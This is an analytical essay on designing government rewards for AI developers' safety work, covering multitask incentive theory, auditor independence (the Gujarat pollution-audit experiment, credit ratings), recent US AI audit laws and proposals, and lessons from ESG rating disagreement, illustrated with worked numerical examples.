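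A very large reward could bring the total value back up, because once e2 reaches zero, the developer has no unmeasured work left to cut. In the example, the total returns to 2.67 when the reward reaches 1.67. By then the developer's effort costs more than five times as much as it did without a reward, and none of that effort goes into looking for deception.

This recovery also assumes that enough refusal training can make up for ignoring deception. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the opposite about a builder renovating a house. If the builder ignores the qualities nobody can measure, such as care over details, the job is worth nothing even if it finishes on time. They prove that, under this assumption, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

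### How closely the measure matches the goal

Most measures of safety respond to several kinds of work, but not in proportion to the value of each. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk, and shows how they affect its use in incentive contracts.

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 2 points for each unit of work on refusals and by 1 point for each unit on deception. A unit of work on refusals is still worth 1 to society, and a unit on deception is still worth 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the developer has no motive of its own to do either kind of work and that its cost is half the sum of the squared efforts.

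If the government pays b per point, the developer does 2b units of work on refusals and b units on deception. This work is worth 2b + 3b = 5b and costs 2.5b², which leaves a surplus of 5b − 2.5b². The surplus is largest at b = 1, where it equals 2.5.

If the government could instead pay for the value of the work directly, the developer would do 1 unit of work on refusals and 3 on deception. This work would be worth 10 and cost 5, leaving a surplus of 5. Paying based on the benchmark produces half that surplus. Raising the rate doesn't help, because at a rate of 2 the work costs as much as it is worth and the surplus is zero.

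The two sets of weights can be drawn as arrows, with the goal pointing to (1, 3) and the measure to (2, 1). The best rate is

(1 × 2 + 3 × 1) ÷ (2² + 1²) = 1.

The share of the possible surplus that a reward can achieve is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. If the arrows pointed in the same direction, the reward could achieve the whole surplus. Doubling every score would halve the best rate but leave the share unchanged, because the scores' arrow would still point in the same direction.

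When the effects of effort on the measure are at a right angle to the value of that effort, the best reward rate is zero. For instance, a unit of prevention might improve a developer's incident record by 3 points, while a unit of monitoring might worsen it by 1 point because the developer notices more incidents. If a unit of prevention is worth 1 and a unit of monitoring is worth 3, a reward of 1 per point would lead the developer to add three units of prevention and cut one unit of monitoring. The gain and the loss would cancel out, and the developer would still have to pay for the changes.

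Baker's other property, risk, is a further reason to pay less if the developer dislikes uncertain income.

### The case for small or flat rewards

Some businesses seem to avoid strong incentives when important work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where some companies employ their own salespeople and others use independent agents paid on commission. The best predictor of employing salespeople directly was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales.

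Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Franchisees, who own restaurants under the chain's name, typically keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties but before other costs. Managers of chain-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a bonus would tempt these managers to neglect the long-term value of the business, which franchisees protect because they own it. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither comes from an experiment, and other explanations are possible.

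The argument for flat pay is weaker for AI developers than for employees. An employee on a fixed salary may have no strong reason to favour one task over another, but a developer earns more by selling a more capable model, so it has a strong incentive to put its staff on product work even if the government pays nothing for safety. A reward for measured safety could draw staff from product work instead of from unmeasured safety work.

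The effect of a reward therefore depends on where the extra effort comes from. Suppose a developer moves ten engineers to refusal training, where each adds one unit of value, and each would add three units looking for deception. If five came from the deception team and the rest from product work, the move adds ten units and removes 15. If only two came from the deception team, it removes six. Ignoring the value of the product work, the reward helps as long as fewer than a third of the engineers come from the deception team.

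A smaller reward also may not work. In the $40 million example, a payment below $133 million for passing the review would not motivate the work at all. If a reward that large would draw too much effort away from unmeasured work, the government would do better to offer none.

Another solution is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, and tie only the first worker's pay closely to performance. A government could similarly reward developers for refusal training and give an outside institute a fixed grant to study deception. Separate teams with protected budgets within a developer might have some of the same effect, but managers could still move the best people to the team that earned the reward.

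### Measuring more of the work

Supporters of larger rewards can reply that the regulator should improve its measurements. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home renovations rarely do. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality, which makes it less risky to reward speed.

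The reward tied to the new measure doesn't need to be large. In the original example, a reward of 1 for refusal work eliminated the work on deception. If the regulator found a way to measure deception work too, and paid 0.5 per unit for it, the developer would do as much deception work as before either reward was introduced. Its work on refusals would rise to 1.67 units, and the total value would be 3.67 instead of 2.

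Sometimes a regulator can measure either task but can't afford to measure both every year. It could announce a reward of 1 per unit and choose at random which task to measure after the developer has finished. The developer would expect 0.5 per unit for each task, so it would do 1 unit of each, with a total value of 4. A risk-averse developer would want some compensation for the uncertainty, and the regulator would have to make sure the developer couldn't guess the choice in advance.

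Adding new measures doesn't work for tasks that nobody knows how to measure, which may include some of the most important ones. A new measure can also be misleading. If a test for deception mainly detects clumsy lies, paying for high scores could draw researchers away from looking for subtle ones. The regulator should therefore start with a low payment for a new measure and raise it only if outside researchers find that other safety work hasn't declined.

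### Motives the developer already has

A reward for refusal training reduces a developer's work on deception only because the developer had its own reasons to do some. If m were zero, the developer would never have looked for deception, so there would be no such work for a narrow reward to reduce. A narrow reward is therefore most dangerous when offered to developers that already care most about safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the related point that unpaid effort can matter a great deal when there are several tasks, although one can usually ignore it in theories about a single task.

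The calculations so far assume that the reward doesn't change these motives. A reward might weaken them if, for example, managers came to see safety as a service to the government and stopped doing safety work that it didn't pay for. This could cancel the reward's benefit. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit and γ is still 0.5. If m stays at 1, a reward of 0.5 raises the total value from 1.33 to 1.67. If the reward lowers m to 0.75, the total stays at 1.33.

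Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without incentive pay, but they don't test whether paying people changes their willingness to do so. It is also unknown how AI developers would react. At BP's Texas City refinery, staff completed fewer safety tasks after bonuses stopped depending on them, but this may be because the bonus had weakened some of their own motivation or because they were responding to the end of the payments.

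The risk that a reward will displace unrewarded safety work probably depends on the motive for that work. Customers who pay more for a safer model will still do so when the developer receives a government reward. Employees who do safety work out of conviction may be more sensitive to how the company presents the reward. A regulator could look for displacement by recording how much unrewarded safety work a developer does before the scheme starts, each year afterward, and after any payment ends.

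### When other companies respond

A reward for one company can also change what other companies do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this problem for legal safety standards in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a business then adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Both can invest in the system's safety, and they share the revenue.

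The simplest version has one business, and the finished product earns revenue equal to its safety level. Suppose the companies split this revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the business to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the business will have to reach the standard anyway. The business adds all 0.49 itself and barely breaks even, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the law. A standard of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38, because the developer would still gain by investing nothing.

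Laufer and colleagues found the same drop from 0.50 to 0.49 when the companies could bargain over their shares of the revenue. They also proved that, in this version of the model, some weak standard for the business will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets part of it. But if standards require the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company can invest more because it knows the other can't leave the work to it.

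The model is about legal requirements, but a reward could have the same effect. Suppose the government pays the business 0.06 for reaching a safety level of 0.49. If the developer contributes nothing, the business earns about 0.065 by reaching the target and 0.0625 by ignoring it, so it reaches the target. The developer therefore stops investing, and the government pays for a product that is less safe than before.

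This failure comes from setting the target too low rather than paying too little. Laufer and colleagues find that a standard reduces safety only if it is no higher than the level companies would have reached anyway, and that a standard for the developer alone doesn't reduce safety. A government could therefore set a higher target for businesses or reward developers for their own contribution.

The model assumes both companies can provide the same kind of safety. In practice, a company that makes software for hospitals probably can't remove an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons. The result is more relevant to work either company could do, such as testing a medical chatbot for dangerous advice.

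Competition between developers can cause a different problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety while racing to develop a new AI system. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. A disaster hurts every company and eliminates the winner's prize.

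Giving one company cheaper computing power can make a disaster more likely. The company may use much of it to improve performance, and the added risk can outweigh the benefit of any extra safety work. Suppose performance grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Suppose also that the odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety, but fall with the square of performance. If the company doubles the computing power for both performance and safety, the odds are multiplied by √2 ÷ 2, or about 0.71. A 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster would fall to about 86 percent.

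A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Once rivals can no longer compete, the subsidised company can spend less on performance and more on safety, and the chance of a disaster approaches zero. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed, so the company gains nothing from improving performance further. Jensen and colleagues checked their conclusions by solving the model for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove them.

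Subsidising a careful company doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often reduce safety. In some cases the rivals cut corners to keep up, and the careful company can't make up for it.

UChicago Harris (2026) describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which a race becomes riskier as more companies join, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. When there are few companies, as in frontier AI, giving them more resources may make the race safer.

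However, cheaper computing power does not reward safety, because careless companies get it too. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier model, from *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), that did include payments for safe development. In that model, both these payments and taxes on unsafe development reduced risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation.

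The form of the reward could matter as much as its size. In the race model, a fixed cash payment would not change how a company used its computing power, because the next chip would cost the same as before. Cash could still speed up the race if a developer was short of money, but discounted computing power would make racing cheaper for any developer. A government that rewards safety work should therefore pay in cash.

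## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

Most of the rewards described so far depend on someone outside the company judging its work. In the $40 million example, the reward had to be $133 million because a developer that skipped the work still passed the review 60 percent of the time. If better auditors cut that false-pass rate to 20 percent, a reward of $57 million would be enough. The government's expected payment would fall from $120 million to $51 million, so it could spend up to $69 million more on each review without increasing its total expected spending.

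Stricter auditors would probably also fail more developers that had done the work. Even if the chance of passing such a developer fell from 90 to 70 percent, the smallest reward would be $80 million and the expected payment $56 million.

### Why developers shouldn't choose their auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, or hire several and submit only the best report. If three auditors each have a 20 percent chance of passing a developer that skipped the work, and their mistakes are independent, that developer has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one pass. This raises the smallest reward that would make the work worthwhile from $57 million to $78 million, even though each auditor is as accurate as before.

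Auditors also want to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If the auditor would lose the client by giving it a failing report, an honest fail costs the auditor $10 million. If a false pass has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to be $100 million to outweigh that loss, and a small auditing organisation could never pay that much.

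AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, the state has required its most polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years.

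They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest to hire auditors as usual. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating a price with the plant. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
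- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, many auditors made up results. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

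Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The same audit firms also reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution.

Better auditing improved the regulator's information and also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

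The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them at once, except the accuracy pay, which came a year later. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

If the same package cut false passes in the $40 million example by 80 percent, from 0.6 to 0.12, the smallest reward would be $51 million. But there is no particular reason to expect the same reduction for AI. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the chimney. Evaluators can similarly repeat a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they can't check in this way whether a developer searched hard enough for signs of deception. Gujarat also had plenty of audit firms to assign, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

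### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors rather than issuers. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Comparing ratings of the same bonds rules out many other explanations, although this wasn't an experiment.

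Later ratings failed on a much larger scale. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Issuers' payments were part of the cause, but the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Better incentives won't help much if auditors don't know how to measure the risk, which is often the case with AI.

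In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress replaced the requirement with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. Governments considering assigned auditors for AI should expect similar resistance.

### Paying auditors to look hard

Even an auditor the government has chosen may do as little as possible. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must use private regulators that the government licenses. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good evaluation tools and staff, and the companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be. Some companies are always safe and some never are, but others are safe only if their regulator is good enough to catch unsafe behaviour.

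Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $3 million more than a superficial one. It catches an unsafe developer 80 percent of the time, while the superficial one never does. The developer takes precautions only if it faces a thorough evaluator. The government can offer the evaluator $5 million in three ways:

| When the government pays | Evaluator's profit if thorough | Evaluator's profit if superficial |
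|---|---|---|
| Always | $2 million | $5 million |
| Only for catching an unsafe developer (a bounty) | −$3 million | $0 |
| Always, unless the evaluator misses unsafe behaviour | $2 million | $0 |

A fixed payment gives the evaluator no reason to be thorough. The bounty also fails, because thorough evaluation makes the developer careful, so the evaluator collects no bounty and loses the $3 million it spent. If the developer ignored the evaluator and stayed unsafe, a thorough evaluator would make an average profit of $1 million (0.8 × 5 − 3).

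Bova and colleagues recommend the third kind of payment, which they call a vigilant incentive. It rewards the evaluator for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as catching it. They add that the payments shouldn't be too generous unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders, because very strict evaluation can also slow low-risk development.

The table assumes that the government always finds out when an evaluator has missed something. In the example, it must catch these misses more than 60 percent of the time for thoroughness to pay. If it catches them only 20 percent of the time, the payment has to exceed $15 million. Waiting for disasters would reveal far too few mistakes, so the government would have to repeat some of the evaluations itself, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

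The model has other assumptions that don't fit AI very well. It has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most, whereas frontier AI has a handful of each. A developer may also struggle to tell how thorough its evaluator is. A developer that can't tell won't be deterred by the evaluator's investment, although it may still get caught.

### Sharing out a limited number of inspections

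There may not be enough good auditors to examine every developer each year. Fallah and Jordan studied how a principal should divide a fixed number of inspections among several agents. The principal inspects each agent at most once and sets each agent's probability of inspection in advance.

Suppose five developers could each run the $40 million safety programme, and the government has two inspection teams, each able to inspect one developer a year. Each developer has a 40 percent chance of being inspected. If inspections are always accurate and disasters are too rare to affect the calculation, the payment to each developer must be at least $40 million ÷ 0.4, or $100 million, for a total of $500 million. A third team would raise the chance of inspection to 60 percent and cut the total to $333 million, so it would be worth hiring at any price below $167 million.

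Inspections and payments are partial substitutes. When inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the agent more. When safety becomes more expensive, the payment rises too, but the best number of inspections can fall, because an agent with more money at stake needs less checking.

Fallah and Jordan also study a case in which agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The principal may stop inspecting many of the expensive ones and spend its whole budget on the others. Agents therefore have a reason to make themselves expensive to inspect. An AI developer could do this by keeping disorganised records or spending months negotiating a confidentiality agreement. A government could prevent this by making prompt access a condition of the reward and charging developers for any extra inspection time they cause.

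### California's new audit laws

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems. SB 813 creates a class of officially designated independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

Under SB 813, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it at "reasonable market rates", according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The payment can't depend on the auditor's conclusions, but the hope of being hired again can still create a conflict of interest. The law gives auditors no right of access, so they see only what their contract with the developer allows.

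In return, the developer may gain an advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording doesn't require a favourable result, so a developer could presumably cite an audit that found serious faults, though the other side could use those findings against it. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

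Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much stronger protection. The April 2025 version would have given them immunity from civil liability for harm caused by certified models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law includes neither provision.

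Passing an audit could be worth much more to a developer if it gave immunity from lawsuits than if it only made losing one less likely. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a lawsuit worth $1 billion. Immunity would save it an average of $20 million a year, while cutting the chance of losing to 1.8 percent would save $2 million. Neither saving would cover a $40 million safety programme. Immunity would also remove the developer's legal reason to be careful after certification, so a false pass would do more damage.

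Under AB 1405, auditors can't audit a company if they have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't review their own earlier work. They also can't seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor may hope that a favorable report will lead to a job offer.

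Moves to AI companies are common in a field with few experts. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment guide by Ziosi and others, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A ban on such moves would protect auditors' independence, but it could also discourage good people from becoming auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Officials must publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and open the register by December 2027. He also asked for advice on stronger measures, including stationing verifiers in developers' offices.

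Governor Newsom's advisers published their recommendations in November. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and would give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

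The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would make its system more like Gujarat's. Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors, to help fund a public computing service. If developers still chose their auditors, a percentage surcharge would give them one more reason to buy a cheap audit. A fixed charge per developer would avoid this. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

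### Other laws, bills and pledges

The Illinois legislature went further than California on audits in May 2026, when it passed SB 315. The bill requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire outside auditors every year, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled after its passage that he would sign it. The auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, and the attorney general can see their reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Developers publish only a summary. The auditors mainly check whether the developer has complied with the law, and a good report earns no reward beyond confirming compliance.

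Like the FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act would rely on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the federal bill in June. It would have developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year to judge both whether the developer's safety policies were adequate and whether the developer followed them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead have the government test AI systems, through a programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and would have to hand over materials such as code and model weights on request.

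| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Access | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California law) | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Evidence to use in a lawsuit |
| November recommendations (California) | Possibly the state | Sufficient access to models | Compliance |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Compliance |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Compliance |
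| AI Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | No private auditor; the Department of Energy tests | Code, weights and other materials on request | Permission to deploy |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a system in which private testers would examine frontier models and the government could block the release of those that failed. Passing would then be worth as much as the right to sell the model, possibly billions of dollars. Few subsidies could match that incentive, but developers would also have far more to gain from a lenient tester.

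Anthropic's accompanying policy framework partly addresses this problem. It would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and let them publish their criticisms, subject to limits on confidential information. These terms are better than those in METR's agreement with OpenAI, which let OpenAI approve METR's text. The framework also suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common pool, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

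Developers have also made voluntary promises. The White House accord of September 2026 includes an external auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Because the accord isn't legally enforceable, a company that picked a lenient auditor would face no penalty. The same month, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it (ANI, 2026).

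Embedded evaluators can notice things that an annual visit would miss, such as a safety test that managers cut short. But the company decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement, and people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise each other. A government could reduce these risks by choosing the evaluators and rotating them between companies. For now, a good result only improves the company's reputation. A voluntary audit may also signal how careful the company already was.

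### Private verifiers or a public agency

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments can't keep up with AI. Private organisations can pay higher salaries and change their tests without waiting for new regulations. Competition might also lead them to invent better tests, if they compete on accuracy rather than leniency. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, private regulators balanced safety against overregulation better than a government that regulated the companies directly.

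The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member state commission to set AI safety standards. It argued that no seven people could have enough expertise for every field in which companies use AI. But the Chamber and other business groups have described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", which is a problem for private verification too.

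A public agency has no clients to lose and can demand access by law. Its staff can have security clearances, which matter for tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks. It can also compare results across developers without negotiating a separate agreement with each one.

But public inspectors have weaknesses too. Before the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors relied on the same misleading injury rates as BP did. In Gujarat, the regulator had accepted false audit reports for years. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a later experiment there that more than doubled how often the regulator inspected a random group of plants, but found no clear fall in average pollution. The regulator already used its own judgment to target the worst polluters, so the extra inspections mostly reached plants it was unlikely to punish.

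Choosing inspections at random stops developers from predicting when they will be checked, but it ignores what an experienced official may know about where to look. A regulator could choose most of its inspections at random and keep the rest for developers that have had recent incidents or complaints from staff.

Whether auditors are public or private may matter less than who hires and checks them. A public agency could assign private teams to developers, pay them from a compulsory levy and repeat a random sample of their work. If each of five developers needed a $5 million review every year and the agency repeated one of the five, the levy would have to raise $30 million a year. If this arrangement cut the false-pass rate from 60 to 20 percent in the $40 million example, the government's expected payments to the five developers would fall by about $343 million.

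The agency should tie an auditor's pay to accuracy only for results that another team can check by repeating the test. If two teams run the same refusal test on the same model and get very different results, one of them probably did it badly. But two teams that disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate may both have done good work, and cutting an auditor's pay for such disagreements would encourage auditors to give whatever answer they expected others to give. The agency should judge findings of this kind by whether the auditor examined the evidence and explained its reasoning.

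## Turning evidence into a company rating: lessons from ESG ratings

A year of testing and auditing might give a regulator a refusal score, an opinion on a developer's safety plan and a list of incidents. To decide whether to pay a reward, the regulator has to combine them. It could give each developer a single safety rating and pay those that score above a cut-off. Developers would know what score to aim for, and officials could compare companies that do different kinds of safety work.

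Investors already use such ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Private agencies collect data on issues such as carbon emissions, labour practices and corruption, and combine them into one score per company. Researchers have compared the agencies' scores for thousands of companies, so there is better evidence on how well company ratings work for ESG than for AI.

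### How much ESG raters disagree

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings from six prominent ESG agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 38 to 71 percent, while credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 99 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*. The ESG agencies rarely gave a company opposite ratings, but they disagreed enough that it was hard to tell leading companies from average ones.

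Suppose a regulator paid every company in the top half of one agency's list. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 71 percent means a quarter of the paid companies would be in the bottom half of the other agency's list. At 38 percent, more than a third would be. With credit ratings, the share would be about one in 20.

Credit raters predict a definite event, failure to repay, so they can later check whether they were right. ESG and AI safety have no equivalent event that happens often enough to test ratings against. Even close agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the collapse of top-rated mortgage securities showed.

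### Measurement, scope and weights

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into a common list of 64 attributes and used it to reconstruct each agency's ratings. This let them divide the disagreement between agencies into three parts: measuring the same attribute differently (measurement), covering different attributes (scope), and giving the same attributes different importance (weights).

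Imagine two raters scoring one AI developer out of 100. Rater A covers refusal of harmful requests, where the developer scores 80, and security of model weights, where it scores 60 because its written security policy looks good. Rater A counts both equally and gives the developer 70. We can turn this into Rater B's score one change at a time:

| Change | Source of disagreement | New score |
|---|---|---|
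| Rater B tests security with a staged break-in and gives it 20 instead of 60 | Measurement | 50 |
| Rater B counts security as 60 percent of the score and refusals as 40 percent | Weights | 44 |
| Rater B adds incident reporting, which scores 20 and makes up a quarter of the total | Scope | 38 |

The size of each step depends partly on the order of the changes, but the two raters end up 32 points apart even though neither made an arithmetic mistake. If the cut-off for the reward were 50, the developer would qualify under one rating but not the other.

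For the ESG agencies, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for only 6 percent. In an earlier draft that covered five agencies, the shares were 50, 37 and 13 percent, so the exact figures depend on the sample, but measurement was the largest source both times. If a government published an official list of safety categories and weights, more than half of the disagreement might therefore remain.

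Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. Similarly, a reviewer who considers an AI developer responsible might interpret a vague security policy generously. The rater effect makes a rating with many categories less reliable than it looks. Suppose a rater's score in each of six categories is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically off by about 4 points. But if each error combines a shared error of 8 points, from the rater's general opinion of the company, with a separate error of 6 points, the average is typically off by more than 8.

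### Whether more disclosure helps

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that ESG agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One plausible reason is that additional information gives raters more to interpret. More disclosure might be expected to reduce disagreement, since agencies that lack data often use proxies, and different agencies choose different ones. The agencies also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies.

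Raters of AI companies could easily disagree in the same way. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs, so three raters could each have reported a different one.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) recommends that companies disclose ESG data in a standard form, since carbon emissions figures mean little if each company counts emissions differently. Raters would still disagree, but about opinions rather than facts. An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to report results from the same refusal test.

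### Combining noisy ratings

Ratings can disagree and still be useful. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) treats each rating as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise. If half the variation in a rating is noise, a simple comparison of ratings with share returns will show only half of the true effect.

To correct for this, they first predicted one agency's ratings from those of the others. If the agencies make unrelated mistakes, the prediction keeps what their ratings have in common and leaves out most of the noise. They then compared share returns with the predicted ratings instead of the originals.

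The data covered seven agencies and 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. The average correlation between the agencies' ratings was only 0.36, yet the correction increased the estimated effect of ESG performance on returns by a median factor of 2.1. It also replaced 46 percent of the companies in one extreme fifth of the ratings from MSCI, a leading agency.

The method requires at least two other ratings for each one it corrects. It can fail if one agency's scores influence another's, or if several agencies rely on the same estimated data. It also needs ratings of many companies, so a regulator overseeing only a handful of AI developers would probably have to take a simple average of the ratings.

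Averaging several raters' scores can still make a reward much cheaper. In the earlier example of the $40 million safety programme, we can suppose that a developer that carries out the programme deserves a rating of 60 and one that skips it deserves 40. The cut-off is 50, and each rater's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Rating used | Careful developer passes | Careless developer passes | Smallest reward | Government's expected payment |
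|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 69% | 31% | $104 million | $72 million |
| Average of three raters with unrelated errors | 81% | 19% | $65 million | $53 million |
| Average of three raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 73% | 27% | $87 million | $64 million |

More than half of the saving on the expected payment disappears if the raters tend to make the same mistakes. A regulator should therefore prefer raters that collect their own evidence, even if that costs more.

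### Whether governments should standardise ratings

Berg, Jay and colleagues opposed an official standard for ESG ratings. They argued that it would lock in an imperfect measure, that companies would learn to manipulate it, and that raters would have less reason to improve their methods.

They also doubted that any single set of weights could represent what society wants. Suppose three officials rank security, refusals and incident reporting. The first prefers them in that order. The second puts refusals first, then reporting, then security, and the third puts reporting first, then security, then refusals. Voting on each pair gives no consistent ranking, because majorities prefer security to refusals, refusals to reporting, and reporting to security.

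This objection is less serious for a government reward than for investors. Investors can each choose a rating that fits their values, but a government has to decide what it is paying for, even if its decision is imperfect. The risk of manipulation is more serious for a government reward, because money would depend directly on the formula.

Berg, Jay and colleagues point out that because an ESG score is a weighted average, a company can treat one group of employees worse, treat another better and keep the same score. An AI developer could likewise let its security deteriorate and make up the lost points by publishing more documents. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum score in each category.

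The European Union has regulated ESG raters without standardising their ratings. Under rules that began to apply in July 2026, raters based in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. They must publish information about their methods, manage conflicts of interest and keep their ratings separate from certain other businesses, such as consulting. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance results into one score must disclose the weights. These disclosures make disagreements between raters easier to understand, but may not reduce them, because raters still choose their own methods.

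### Existing ratings of AI developers

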